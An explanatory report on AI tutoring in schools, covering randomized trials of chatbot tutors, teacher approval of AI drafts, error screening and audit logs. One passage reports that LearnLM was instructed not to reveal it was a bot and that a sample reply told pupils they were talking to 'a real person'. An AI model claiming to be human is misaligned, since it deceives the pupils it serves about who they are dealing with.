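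Stepped hints give a pupil only as much help as she needs to continue. The puddle chatbot might point to the chalk lines, then to washing on a line, and only then to the air. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) call the goal "productive friction" in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. Pupils guess or fish for answers when there is too little friction, and give up or spend the whole lesson on a few questions when there is too much. The last hint usually comes close to the solution, so a pupil can get the answer by clicking through all the hints.

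Asking questions instead of giving solutions is often called Socratic tutoring. In one exchange with Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice site Khan Academy, a pupil asked whether an angle was 60 degrees. Khanmigo confirmed it and asked how the pupil had worked it out. The pupil replied that the angle was smaller than 90 degrees and all the other options were bigger.

However, a chatbot that may only ask questions can still do the pupil's thinking. "Could the water have gone into the air?" gives away the answer. Ul Haq (2026), in *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human–AI cocreation*, points out that the problem is worse in open-ended projects, where there is no single answer to hold back. If a chatbot asks a group "What if you designed a phone app?", it has supplied an idea the pupils were supposed to come up with themselves.

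Asking pupils to explain a right answer guards against the possibility that it might have been guessed or copied. Pupils can also check the chatbot's claims. For example, the chatbot could claim that the Sun boils puddles and ask a pupil which of her observations counts against this. This gives her practice in checking, a habit that pupils who rely too much on AI lack, although she can paste the request into another chatbot.

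A delay is the easiest of the five for software to enforce. It gives the pupil time to think, but she may not use it to think. None of the school trials described here tested a delay on its own, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the experiment with adults.

### An unrestricted chatbot against one that gives hints

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two chatbots at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 took part, in about fifty classes. The experiment filled four 90-minute maths sessions, on topics that made up about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The researchers assigned whole classes at random to one of three groups:

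- The control group practised with textbooks and class notes.
- The "GPT Base" group also had OpenAI's GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, with little more than an instruction to act as a maths tutor.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had the same model with a much longer system prompt. For each problem, it included the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on hints. It told the model to give away as little as possible, to ask for the pupil's working before helping, and to ask for an explanation if the pupil simply typed the right answer.

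In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised with the resources assigned to their group, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

| Group | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

If the control group had averaged 30 marks out of 100 on both parts, GPT Base pupils would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. GPT Tutor pupils would have scored about 68 and 30.

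Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch". Many asked it for the answer. GPT-4 solved only about half of the problems correctly, so some pupils were copying mistakes. Current models would make far fewer errors on high-school maths, but that would probably make copying more tempting.

Pupils who had used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A teacher who asks a class whether the chatbot helped will therefore get an unreliable answer.

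Only the exam score measures the pupil alone, because the practice score includes the tool's help. A school that looked only at practice would have preferred the unrestricted chatbot to the textbook, even though the chatbot lowered exam scores. It would also have strongly favoured GPT Tutor, although KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils who used GPT Tutor "did no better" on the exam than those who had no AI.

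The trial is good evidence that a well-designed prompt can prevent most of the harm, but it cannot show which part of the prompt did so. GPT Tutor required an attempt, gave hints, asked for explanations and had the correct solutions, and the trial tested these features only in combination. The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so the results do not show what pupils remembered a week or a term later.

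### Khanmigo over two years

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, a tutor that withholds answers and replies with hints and questions about the problem on the screen. The study ran in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during existing remedial maths sessions. These were daily blocks of 25 to 40 minutes for groups of roughly four to eight pupils.

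The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, and in 14 of the 18 schools these already included some practice software without a chatbot. The trial therefore compares a package of structured practice and an AI tutor with each school's usual lessons.

The researchers report the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. Over a school year, the grades with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 standard deviations more than the others, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain was 0.02 in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more. The difference between the two years could also be due to chance.

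A larger figure, 0.14, estimates the effect of a full second year in the programme. Pupils left the remedial sessions as their maths improved, so the 0.08 includes many who were no longer using the software. The 0.14 may be too high, because it assumes that pupils who had left the sessions kept no benefit from them. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, focuses on 0.14 in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, and says that Khan Academy did not design or run the trial.

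Little of the gain seems to have come from the AI tutor. The gain per hour of practice was similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. Among pupils who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week improved more, but the number of chats made no difference once the researchers accounted for skills mastered.

The simplest explanation is that pupils seldom used the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils in the second year to their exercise records. Of these pupils, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days she practised. When she made a mistake in an exercise session, which is when a tutor ought to be most useful, she messaged it 17% of the time.

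| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something off the subject, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret, because a pupil who types "48" may be making no effort or may be doing what a Socratic tutor asked. Even if every bare answer counts as effort, pupils rarely raised a question or explained a step themselves.

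### Practice that makes the tutor harder to ignore

The same district also hosted a trial of a tutor that was harder for pupils to avoid. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues built a maths practice platform called NUMI, and more than 6,000 middle-school pupils used it for one lesson in March 2026. About a week later, the pupils took a short test without it.

Before trying a question in NUMI, a pupil can press "Help me get started" to see two possible first steps, one correct and one based on a plausible mistake. She picks one, and NUMI shows her whether it was right and why. The button then disappears until she has attempted two more questions. After her first mistake, NUMI takes her through the solution step by step. After later mistakes, it alternates between this step-by-step guidance and letting her review the solution. Pupils who did not have the AI saw only a worked solution after each mistake.

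Half the pupils also had a mastery rule, which required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The researchers reasoned that pupils would have to solve the next question themselves, so they would have a reason to understand a solution instead of copying it. They randomly assigned the AI and the mastery rule separately to individual pupils. They also gave each pupil one of two topics at random, then tested both. The topic a pupil was not given served as a check, because the practice could not have caused an AI effect there.

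Without the AI, the mastery rule raised the share of pupils who got three correct answers in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. A week later, pupils with the rule scored no better than those without it. Pupils can get three in a row because they understand the material, but also through luck or because they have just seen several similar questions.

Under the mastery rule, pupils with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one attempt fewer to reach a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer. Some of the early advantage came from the "Help me get started" button, which gave pupils help before they answered.

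On the test a week later, 40.2% of pupils who had both the AI and the mastery rule correctly answered the question on their first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those who had the rule alone. That gap amounts to about one more correct answer in a class of 30. If the AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. There was essentially no difference between the two groups on the untaught topic. Without the mastery rule, the AI made almost no difference to test results.

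Oreopoulos told FutureEd, a US education think tank, that the trial gave "some hints" of a benefit over software without AI, which seems a fair description. The result still differs from the Turkish one, because the hint-giving tutor here may have produced a gain that lasted a week, whereas GPT Tutor only avoided harm. The platforms, ages and tests also differed, so the mastery rule may not explain the difference.

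### What the wider research shows

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring published up to the end of August and found very few trials of this quality. Sixty-two used an explicit teaching strategy, such as Socratic questions or limits on help. Ten studies measured whether people learned, and only one tested whether the learning transferred to new material or lasted.

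Many of the other studies had different aims, such as testing whether a model could spot a pupil's mistake. The lack of a learning test is therefore not a failure in itself, but their results do not show that pupils learn. Expert judges can rate a tutor highly for withholding answers and asking good questions even if its pupils learn no more.

Adak and colleagues find that AI tutors can improve learning, depending on how the tutor teaches, whether pupils engage, what the researchers compare it with, and when they test. They did not calculate an average effect because the studies differed too much. In one study they cite, pupils were more engaged when they used a system called Ruffle&Riley than when they read a text, but did not learn significantly more in the short term. NPR's *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy* reports that Stanford's review of more than 800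 papers on AI in schools found very limited evidence, with more promise in carefully designed tools than in general chatbots.

A teacher can copy part of NUMI's test for her own class. A week after the puddle lesson, she could ask pupils to explain, without the chatbot, why a wet slide in the playground dries. One class is far too small to detect a gain of three percentage points, but she would see if most pupils had learned nothing.

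### Clicking through the hints

Pupils can treat hints as a slow way to get the answer. In the Khanmigo trial, minimal replies and clicks on suggested prompts together made up more than a third of messages. The researchers paraphrase one pupil as telling Khanmigo that there was no point in trying again because the answer was already marked wrong. Chalkbeat, a US education news site, reports that many pupils tried to persuade Khanmigo to give them the answers.

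NUMI limits this by rationing its help button, but a pupil can still guess between two options and then read which was right. Requiring her to solve the next question alone is a stronger safeguard because she cannot click past it, but it can also fail, as the mastery rule did on its own.

Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest asking pupils to explain an error, asking how confident they are before they get feedback, or checking again after a delay before deciding that they have mastered a skill. They have not tested these ideas. The pupil's explanation looks the most useful for a teacher, because she can tell a real reason from a copied one more easily than she can tell whether a correct answer was worked out or guessed.

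### Disliking the friction

Some pupils avoid a tutor that makes them work. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that GPT Tutor may have produced no gain in Turkey because pupils lost interest once they realised it would not give them answers. The university instructor whose students went back to commercial chatbots had the same problem.

Pupils also ignore tutors that aren't strict. *One Click Away* cites earlier research in which pupils left practice software without chatbots unused unless schools set aside time for it. In the two trials in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), elementary pupils had dedicated time for an AI literacy tutor, but nearly half of those who worked alone never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a person whose job was to keep them engaged raised use by one to four minutes a week but did not raise achievement. Carly Robinson, one of the researchers,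 told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that they "never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the tutoring works.

One response is to build the tutor into the exercise so that pupils meet it without having to ask. In NUMI, about 42% of pupils with the AI and the mastery rule typed at least one real message about the maths during a single lesson. But putting the chat window in front of pupils isn't enough. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils messaged it. Khan Academy has since redesigned it to start conversations during practice, but the trial ended before schools had that version.

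Another reply is to stop relying on pupils' questions. Angel Chung, a doctoral student at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, told The Hechinger Report that "students usually don't know what they don't know". Her team's tutor chooses the next practice problem to suit each student's level. Adak and colleagues report that, over five months in high schools, students whose problems were chosen this way scored higher on a final exam taken without AI than students given a fixed sequence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but the approach is attractive because students benefit even if they never type a question.

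Teachers can also tell pupils that the chatbot will hold back answers, and why, which may make them less inclined to see it as broken. None of these trials tested that. Buçinca and colleagues' result suggests that pupils' ratings are a poor guide to which design to keep, because the tools pupils dislike may be the ones that make them think.

### An unrestricted chatbot at home

Even a careful school tutor cannot control what pupils ask their phones, as some showed by pasting in answers during the Colleague AI pilot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, suggests the problem could be large. It examined nearly three years of work on ALEKS, an online maths platform. FutureEd reports that the changes in this work appeared only in problems that are easy to hand to an AI, grew steadily, and disappeared under supervision. The researchers could not see what else was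 on students' screens, so they cannot prove that AI was the cause, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

If the pattern is real, it is a reason to do the most important practice in class, where a teacher can see what pupils are using. The Turkish, Khanmigo and NUMI trials all took place in school, and pupils working at home might get less out of the same tutors. The pattern also weakens the case for making a school's tutor less restrictive so that pupils don't leave it. GPT Base was as permissive as anything pupils could use at home, and its users did worse in the exam than pupils with no chatbot.

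Some of the five designs depend more than others on keeping pupils away from other chatbots. Hints, Socratic questions and delays work only while the pupil has no quicker source of the answer. An attempt made in class is still useful if she looks up the answer at home. If she has written in her exercise book that the water soaked into the tarmac, and reads on her phone that evening that it evaporated, she can compare the answer with her own prediction, and her teacher can see in the book what she thought before she looked it up.

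## Teacher approval before AI output reaches pupils

The hint-giving tutors in the Turkish and Tennessee trials sent replies to pupils without a teacher seeing them first. With an approval gate, a person accepts, edits or rejects each output before it reaches pupils. Studies in the UK and India give some idea of what this catches and how much work it takes.

### From draft to release

Suppose a teacher asks for a worksheet on how a puddle dries. The model writes a draft, and the software stores it where pupils can't open it. The teacher checks the draft against a standard, such as the textbook page or the curriculum indicator for the class. If a question wrongly implies that the Sun boils the puddle, she can rewrite the question, or reject the worksheet and ask for another. When she is satisfied, she releases the worksheet to pupils.

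Comments on pupils' work and live tutoring messages can go through the same steps, but the conditions are different.

| Output | Who is waiting | What the teacher can check it against | Who sees a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheet or lesson plan | Nobody yet | Textbook, curriculum indicator | The whole class |
| Comment on a pupil's work | One pupil, for days | The work and the marking criteria | One pupil |
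| Live tutoring message | One pupil, for seconds | The problem and the pupil's last message | One pupil |

Software can hold a message until the teacher presses "approve", but it can't make the teacher read it. Designers also have to decide what happens when the teacher doesn't respond. If the software sends messages anyway after a minute, pupils receive unapproved output whenever the teacher is busy, but if it holds them indefinitely, pupils are stuck waiting.

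For longer materials, one approval at the end may come too late. Ma and Wang, in *Faculty Governance by Design*, describe POSED, a system that drafts university engineering lectures and stops for approval at several stages. The lecturer first selects, edits or deletes the proposed learning objectives and subtopics, then approves an outline, all before the system writes any slides. Ma and Wang argue that the polish of a finished-looking draft distracts the reader from deeper faults, such as a test that doesn't match the objectives. They report that lecturers spend about two hours reviewing and editing each lecture, against an estimated 10 to 20 hours preparing one by hand. These are rough figures from people assessing their own system, but the order of approvals makes sense for schools too, because a teacher who disagrees with a lesson's aim can change it before the slides are written.

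### Tutors who vetted every message

Teacher approval is hardest to apply to live tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, describes a seven-week trial in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The AI tutor was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching.

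On the Eedi platform, pupils who got the first question in a unit wrong received either a pre-written hint or tutoring by text chat. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to hints and 74 to tutoring, then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, ran both kinds of session. In supervised sessions, LearnLM drafted each message from the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, and the tutor edited the draft until they were happy to send it as their own.

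LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts, and the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. The researchers' headline figure of 76.4% also counts drafts in which a tutor changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. Half of all edits changed 59 characters or fewer, which is only a few words.

Tutors mostly edited LearnLM's drafts for reasons other than accuracy. The researchers attributed 44.3% of edits to pacing, 33.6% to factual or contextual clarity and 19.5% to tone. Pacing edits often let a pupil move on when the draft would have kept asking questions. In one case, a pupil had the right answer and the draft asked her to explain it in her own words. The tutor deleted the request and gave the explanation herself. That may have kept a bored pupil on the platform, but it also removed the kind of question that makes pupils think. Edits aren't always improvements, and the trial did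 not measure which ones helped.

Pupils who had supervised LearnLM sessions did at least as well as those who had a human tutor alone. The success rates below are the researchers' estimates, adjusted for pupils' performance before the trial.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
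| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most interesting because the pupil answers a question on a new topic without help. The 5.5-point gap between the two kinds of tutoring is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points in favour of the human tutors to 12.4 in favour of LearnLM. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. The next unit usually followed on the same day, so the result is weak evidence of what pupils remembered later.

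The trial had no group in which LearnLM's messages went out unchecked. It shows that AI drafts plus an expert tutor can match an expert tutor, but not how much the tutors' checks contributed. The tutors may have rescued the sessions by letting frustrated pupils leave, or LearnLM might have done just as well alone. Google and Eedi also have an interest in the answer.

### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

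The researchers report no harmful drafts and five with factual errors (0.1%). In one, LearnLM drafted a question asking whether a pupil was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. In another, Chinese characters appeared in the middle of an English sentence.

However, the tutors who later looked for errors reviewed only the drafts that somebody had edited or rewritten, so they would have missed any wrong message that a tutor approved unchanged. They found five errors in 926 such drafts, a rate of about 0.5%, but the rate among the other 2,691 is unknown. If it was 1%, about 27 errors reached pupils. The true number may well be close to zero, since the model's prompt included the correct answer and an explanation. Checking a few hundred of the approved messages would have shown whether it was, and a school that requires teacher approval should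 do the same.

Tutor approval also changed what pupils could fairly be told. LearnLM's instructions forbade it to reveal that it was a bot, and one of its sample replies to rude pupils reminded them that they were speaking to "a real person". The researchers had told pupils beforehand that tutors might use AI. The reminder was roughly true because a tutor approved each line, but it would have been a lie if the AI had replied unsupervised.

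### How many pupils one tutor can supervise

Tutors liked the arrangement, and 14 of the 17 chose "supporting multiple students at the same time" as its most useful feature. After the trial, the researchers estimated the gain with a small simulation in which six tutors worked and six others played pupils. New sessions started every minute until the working tutor could no longer cope.

Tutors approving LearnLM's drafts handled 3.5 conversations at once, compared with 2.3 for tutors working alone. But the supervised sessions took longer, at 5.1 minutes against 3.9, so the number of sessions per hour rose only from about 35 to 41. The cost per session, almost all of it the tutor's pay, fell from £1.00 to £0.86.

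A typical supervised session in the trial had about eight turns. If the simulated sessions were similar, with one draft per turn, each tutor handled about 330 drafts an hour, or one every 11 seconds. In that time she had to read the pupil's message, read the draft and decide what to do with it. This pace is quick but plausible for one-line maths messages, and much less plausible for a paragraph of feedback on an essay.

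At 3.5 conversations per tutor, a class of 30 pupils all chatting at once would need nine tutors. Eedi needs far fewer because pupils enter a chat only after making a mistake, and its tutors have no other duties. A teacher working alone in a classroom has no team of tutors to help.

### Lesson plans that one person checks for many

Approving a lesson plan once and then sharing it spreads the cost of checking. Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2025), in *Shiksha Copilot*, studied a lesson-planning tool of this kind in government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. It had 1,043 teachers and a team of 23 curators, who were experienced teachers and student educators with a degree in the subject. The plans went through several gates:

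1. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafts the learning objectives for a textbook chapter, and a curator corrects them.
2. The model writes an English lesson plan from the corrected objectives and passages from the textbook.
3. A curator rates and revises each block of the plan, such as an activity or a set of questions.
4. A translation model turns the plan into Kannada, the state's main language, and a Kannada-medium curator revises it.
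5. Teachers open the finished plan, make their own copy and change it if they want to.

The English plans needed little work. Curators edited 314 of 7,744 blocks (4.1%), and most edits only changed the formatting. They changed the content of about 1.2% of blocks, often multiple-choice questions with wrong or repeated options.

By contrast, curators edited 94.4% of the blocks in the Kannada plans, nearly always because of the language. In one plan, the translation model used a word for "glasses" in a lesson about mirrors, and in maths it confused symmetry with uniformity. A school that tested the tool only in English would have missed these errors.

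The objectives were weak in both languages, and everything else was based on them. For a lesson on the reflection of light, GPT-4o wrote objectives that covered basic definitions but left out image formation and types of mirror. Curators found that once they had corrected the objectives, the plans rarely needed much editing. One said that "an expert teacher is definitely required" for the objectives but perhaps not for the plans.

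An edit rate also depends on who is checking. Individual curators' rates ran from 0% to 16.67%, and they varied much more between curators than between subjects. Each plan had only one curator, so we can't tell whether the one who edited nothing had better drafts or lower standards. Having a second curator check a tenth of the plans, without seeing the first one's edits, would answer that with little extra work. This matters because any error a curator misses is copied along with the plan. Teachers made 1,480 copies of Kannada plans, and the researchers analysed only 26 curated originals. If there were no other originals, each was copied about 57 times on average.

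### The teacher's own check

Teachers changed only 85 (1.5%) of the 5,542 plans they made from the curated versions. Dennison and colleagues argue that this wasn't blind trust. In interviews, teachers described adapting plans in their heads, and one said she submits a one-page plan for a lesson that may take 10 to 15 class periods. That is believable, but the log would be the same if they had not read the plans.

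Many users needed lesson plans mainly to meet a paperwork requirement, since Karnataka requires teachers to submit them in writing. About 61% of users made all of their plans in a single day. Some officials insisted on handwritten copies because they thought writing a plan out makes a teacher engage with it. Copying by hand is a slow and crude check, but it makes it hard to submit a plan without reading it.

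Teachers reported saving about two hours a week on planning. The researchers did not measure what pupils learned.

### What teachers will hand over

Curators in Karnataka had to correct AI-written objectives because the tool produced them by default, whereas teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, who were free to choose, kept control of the objectives. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student, and coded how much each teacher would let AI do on twelve tasks. Nine of the 13 teachers accepted an AI draft or substantial help with lesson plans, but none accepted AI-drafted learning objectives. Eight of the nine would let AI do no more than format the objectives or suggest some.

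Farooq and colleagues call the pattern standard-anchored delegation. A teacher hands over part of a task when something outside the model, such as a textbook or a marking rubric, defines a correct result and she can check the output against it. She can delegate a lesson activity, for example, because she can check whether it serves the objective. If the model also writes the objective, she no longer has an independent standard for checking the activity.

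The same idea explains why teachers who would accept AI marking wanted the model to have a rubric. It may also explain why 11 of the 13 did not use AI to encourage or comfort pupils. No document defines the right thing to write to a girl who has just failed her second test, so the standard is the teacher's knowledge of her.

Having a standard to check AI output against wasn't always enough. Several government-school teachers would not let AI mark quizzes, even though they had the answer keys, because they expected pupils to look for signs of the teacher's own effort. Teachers also need time to apply a standard. Private schools gave teachers more support for checking than government schools did, and one government-school teacher had classes of 50 to 70 pupils.

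The 13 participants described what they did or would do, and nobody observed them. Teachers may describe more careful checking in an interview than they do in practice. One researcher did all the coding, and no second person checked it. The concept is still useful to anyone designing an approval gate. Farooq and colleagues conclude from it that a tool should ask the teacher for the standard before generating anything, then show the output beside that standard. For the puddle worksheet, the screen would show the indicator and the textbook page on one side and the questions on the other.

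People in the study also took a notice such as "made with AI" as a sign of whether the teacher had reviewed the work. A school that labels AI-assisted feedback should probably also say who checked it.

### When only pupils can judge

Some AI drafts have to meet a standard that teachers can only guess at, such as being interesting to 12-year-olds. In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) followed seven US maths teachers who used ChatGPT to rewrite textbook problems around their pupils' interests. The teachers produced 143 problems with 558 prompts, or about four prompts per problem and 80 per teacher.

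The first prompt was usually a request such as making the problem about food. The 415 that followed were revisions the teacher requested after reading a draft. The largest group, 105 prompts, added a specific reference the teacher had chosen, such as the video game Mario Kart. There were 92 prompts that fixed unrealistic numbers or quantities and 64 that fixed unrealistic settings, though one prompt could count in more than one group. ChatGPT had written about half a coin and about shopping for curtain rods, which few seventh-graders do. Only nine prompts dealt with inappropriate or biased content.

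If reading a version and typing the next request takes a minute, a set of 20 problems takes 80 minutes. These teachers were probably more careful than most, because they had two hours of training and worked on camera with two researchers who asked them to explain their choices.

Pupils rated how interesting the rewritten problems were on a scale of 1 to 5. The average of the 3,815 ratings was about 2.5, and roughly half were a 1 or a 2. The textbook originals were not rated, so they might have scored even lower. Pupils often wanted a problem to mention something specific they cared about, but a teacher who approves everything can make only one or two versions for a whole class. Software that uses each pupil's interests can make thirty, but no teacher will have read them before the pupils do.

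Walkington and colleagues suggest a compromise in which pupils supply the interests, the AI writes the problems and the teacher reviews them. Reviewing 30 versions of one problem at 20 seconds each would take the teacher ten minutes. A set of eight problems would take 80 minutes, which would use up the time she saved by having the AI write them.

### What happens when a teacher reads only some

Teachers reach the same limit sooner with live messages. If 30 pupils each send 12 messages over a double lesson, reading the 360 replies takes the teacher two hours at 20 seconds each, or 66 minutes at the Eedi tutors' estimated 11 seconds.

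So the teacher might read a quarter of the 360 replies. If 3% of the replies are wrong, there are 10.8 errors on average, and a random quarter contains 2.7 of them. If she spots 80% of the errors she reads, she stops about 2.2, and about 8.6 reach pupils.

More generally, the number that get through is:

errors × (1 − share of errors that reach the teacher × share of those that she catches)

The two shares multiply, so a very careful teacher can't make up for a small sample. Even if she caught every error in the quarter of messages she checks, 8.1 errors would still get through. It is better to raise the share of errors she sees, by having software pick out the messages most likely to be wrong. The table keeps the assumptions that 3% of messages are wrong and that she catches 80% of the errors she sees. Its two software screens are invented examples.

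| What the teacher reads | Time | Errors that reach her | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 messages | 2 hours | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| A random quarter | 30 minutes | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| The quarter that a weak screen picks, with 35% of the errors | 30 minutes | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| What a good screen flags: 80% of wrong replies and 20% of right ones | 26 minutes | 8.6 | 3.9 |

The good screen flags about 78 messages, of which only about nine are wrong. As with flagged curriculum tags, a teacher may start approving them without checking carefully, and then the 80% in the calculation no longer holds.

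### Whether teachers catch the mistakes

The 80% is an assumption, and perhaps a generous one. People tend to accept even flawed automated suggestions, which psychologists call automation bias. Ma and Wang expect it among lecturers, especially under time pressure. The adults choosing meals showed it even when the suggestions were explained.

There is less evidence on teachers themselves. Walkington and colleagues cite two studies in which teachers struggled to find mistakes in problems that language models had written. Farooq and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people check less when checking is hard, because they weigh the effort against what they stand to gain. If teachers do the same, they would be likely to miss subtle errors in unfamiliar topics, which take the most effort to find.

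Neither the LearnLM team nor Dennison and colleagues planted errors in their drafts, so their approval rates reflect both how good the drafts were and how closely people read them. A rate of 74% or 96% is reassuring only if the reviewers read carefully. The Eedi tutors clearly did some of the time, since one of them caught a single wrong digit. Their comfort with AI also rose over the trial, from 3.4 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, and one admitted to being disappointed when a session came without AI suggestions. Comfort may come from good drafts, but it may also lead to skimming. An approval rate that climbs week by week would be a reason to check, and planting a few known errors each week would show whether the drafts had improved or the reviewers had started skimming.

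A teacher who sees an AI's suggested mark of 14 out of 20 before she reads an essay may approve it where she would otherwise have given 11, and still feel that the mark is her own. None of the studies described here measured how far teachers drift towards a suggested mark, although it would be easy to do. Researchers could give teachers the same essays with a suggestion three marks too high, three marks too low or no suggestion. If the average marks from the high and low groups were three apart, half the six-mark gap between the suggestions, the suggestions would have pulled teachers halfway.

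Until someone runs that experiment, it is safer for the teacher to mark an essay before seeing the AI's mark. This loses most of the time saving, so she might do it for only every fifth essay. If her marks differ more from the AI's on those essays than on the rest, the AI's suggestions have probably been influencing her marks on the rest.

### Software that checks before the teacher does

The simplest software checks test only the form of AI output. In *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education*, Wang (2026) had a model write 544 feedback messages for programming students and used a program to repair faulty ones. After the repairs, 519 contained every required component, such as an observation and a next step. A message can contain all of these and still be wrong, just as a citation can exist without supporting the sentence it follows.

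Judging the content requires a second model. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues built a reviewer that scores AI feedback on 16 points, covering its content, its value for learning and any invented claims. If the feedback scores badly, the system has the tutor model rewrite it or picks the best of several versions. The student sees only what passes, and no teacher has to be involved.

Qian and colleagues compared the reviewer with human experts. Ordinary prompting, with or without a few examples, agreed with the experts only to a limited extent on the quality of the content. The best version was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after extra training on the experts' scores, and it gave the same rating 79.8% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, because two judges who mostly choose the same few scores will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

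κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

Qian and colleagues report a kappa of 0.686. With the 79.8% agreement, this implies that chance alone would produce about 36% agreement, and that the reviewer closed a little over two-thirds of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Many researchers would call that good, but one rating in five differed from the experts', and anyone using the reviewer as a gate needs to know which ones. An overall agreement figure counts all errors the same, although calling decent feedback poor leads to a rewrite and passing an invented claim harms a student.

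The feedback tested was on computer science assignments, and the student submissions were synthetic, though based on real coursework. Feedback on a ten-year-old's story would need its own test. Human experts also tended to judge a piece of feedback as a whole, while the model scored each point more mechanically, so it might well approve a comment that meets every criterion but would discourage the child who reads it.

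A third kind of software predicts which pupils need attention and leaves the messages alone. Wang's estimated which of 215 students on an introductory programming course would keep failing a task over their next two attempts. A rule based on these estimates picked out 17.8% of the cases and caught 25.2% of the persistent failures, about 1.4 times as many as random selection would have caught. With the same advantage, a screen that flagged a quarter of the chatbot's messages would catch about 35% of errors, which is the weak screen in the table. The comparison is only a rough guide, because Wang used old records and predicted student failure rather than chatbot errors. It does suggest that a supplier's promise to send risky messages to a teacher can mean very little unless the supplier says what share of them it finds.

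Ul Haq proposes moving the teacher's approval earlier, to a specification for each activity. The specification sets out the objectives, the task and the product that pupils must create themselves. Software then checks every draft against it for form, teaching function and safety, so the teacher would approve one page instead of 360 messages. He has not tested the proposal, and he warns that a model acting as judge can be biased or mistaken, so developers have to test the judge first on examples that people have labelled.

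A school can test a screen too, by having someone read messages that it let through. If 1% of the passed messages are wrong, a teacher who reads 20 has about an 82% chance of finding no errors. She would need to read about 300 without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. At 20 seconds each, that takes an hour and 40 minutes, which is too long for one lesson, but a department could reasonably share the work once a term and whenever the supplier changes the model.

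## What an audit log must record

A department can check a sample of the messages that a filter let through only if the software kept them. When a parent complains about an answer, the school also needs to know which instructions and sources the model received, and whether a teacher saw the reply before the pupil did.

### Chat logs, usage analytics and audit logs

A school can find out from a chat log what the pupil and the chatbot wrote. *Discovering Self-Regulated Learning Patterns in Chatbot-Powered Education Environment* (2025) uses a typical log from a university writing course, in which each entry has a case ID, a time, the student's prompt and the chatbot's response. This is enough to study how students ask for help, but not to work out which instructions the chatbot had.

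Usage analytics cover how much people use a tool and how well it runs. GenAITEd Ghana, for example, has a separate database table for response times and the amount of text processed. A dashboard built on such figures could show a teacher that 28 of her 30 pupils used the puddle chatbot, but not that it wrongly told them the Sun boils puddles.

An audit log lets a school work out how an AI answer was produced and who was responsible for it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt were in use and who had approved them. These details are often scattered across settings files and emails.

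In this design, a human decision gets its own log entry, which records the person's name, the reason, what the decision covers and any conditions. For example, a headteacher would make such an entry if they let one class use a chatbot without an approval gate for a two-week trial.

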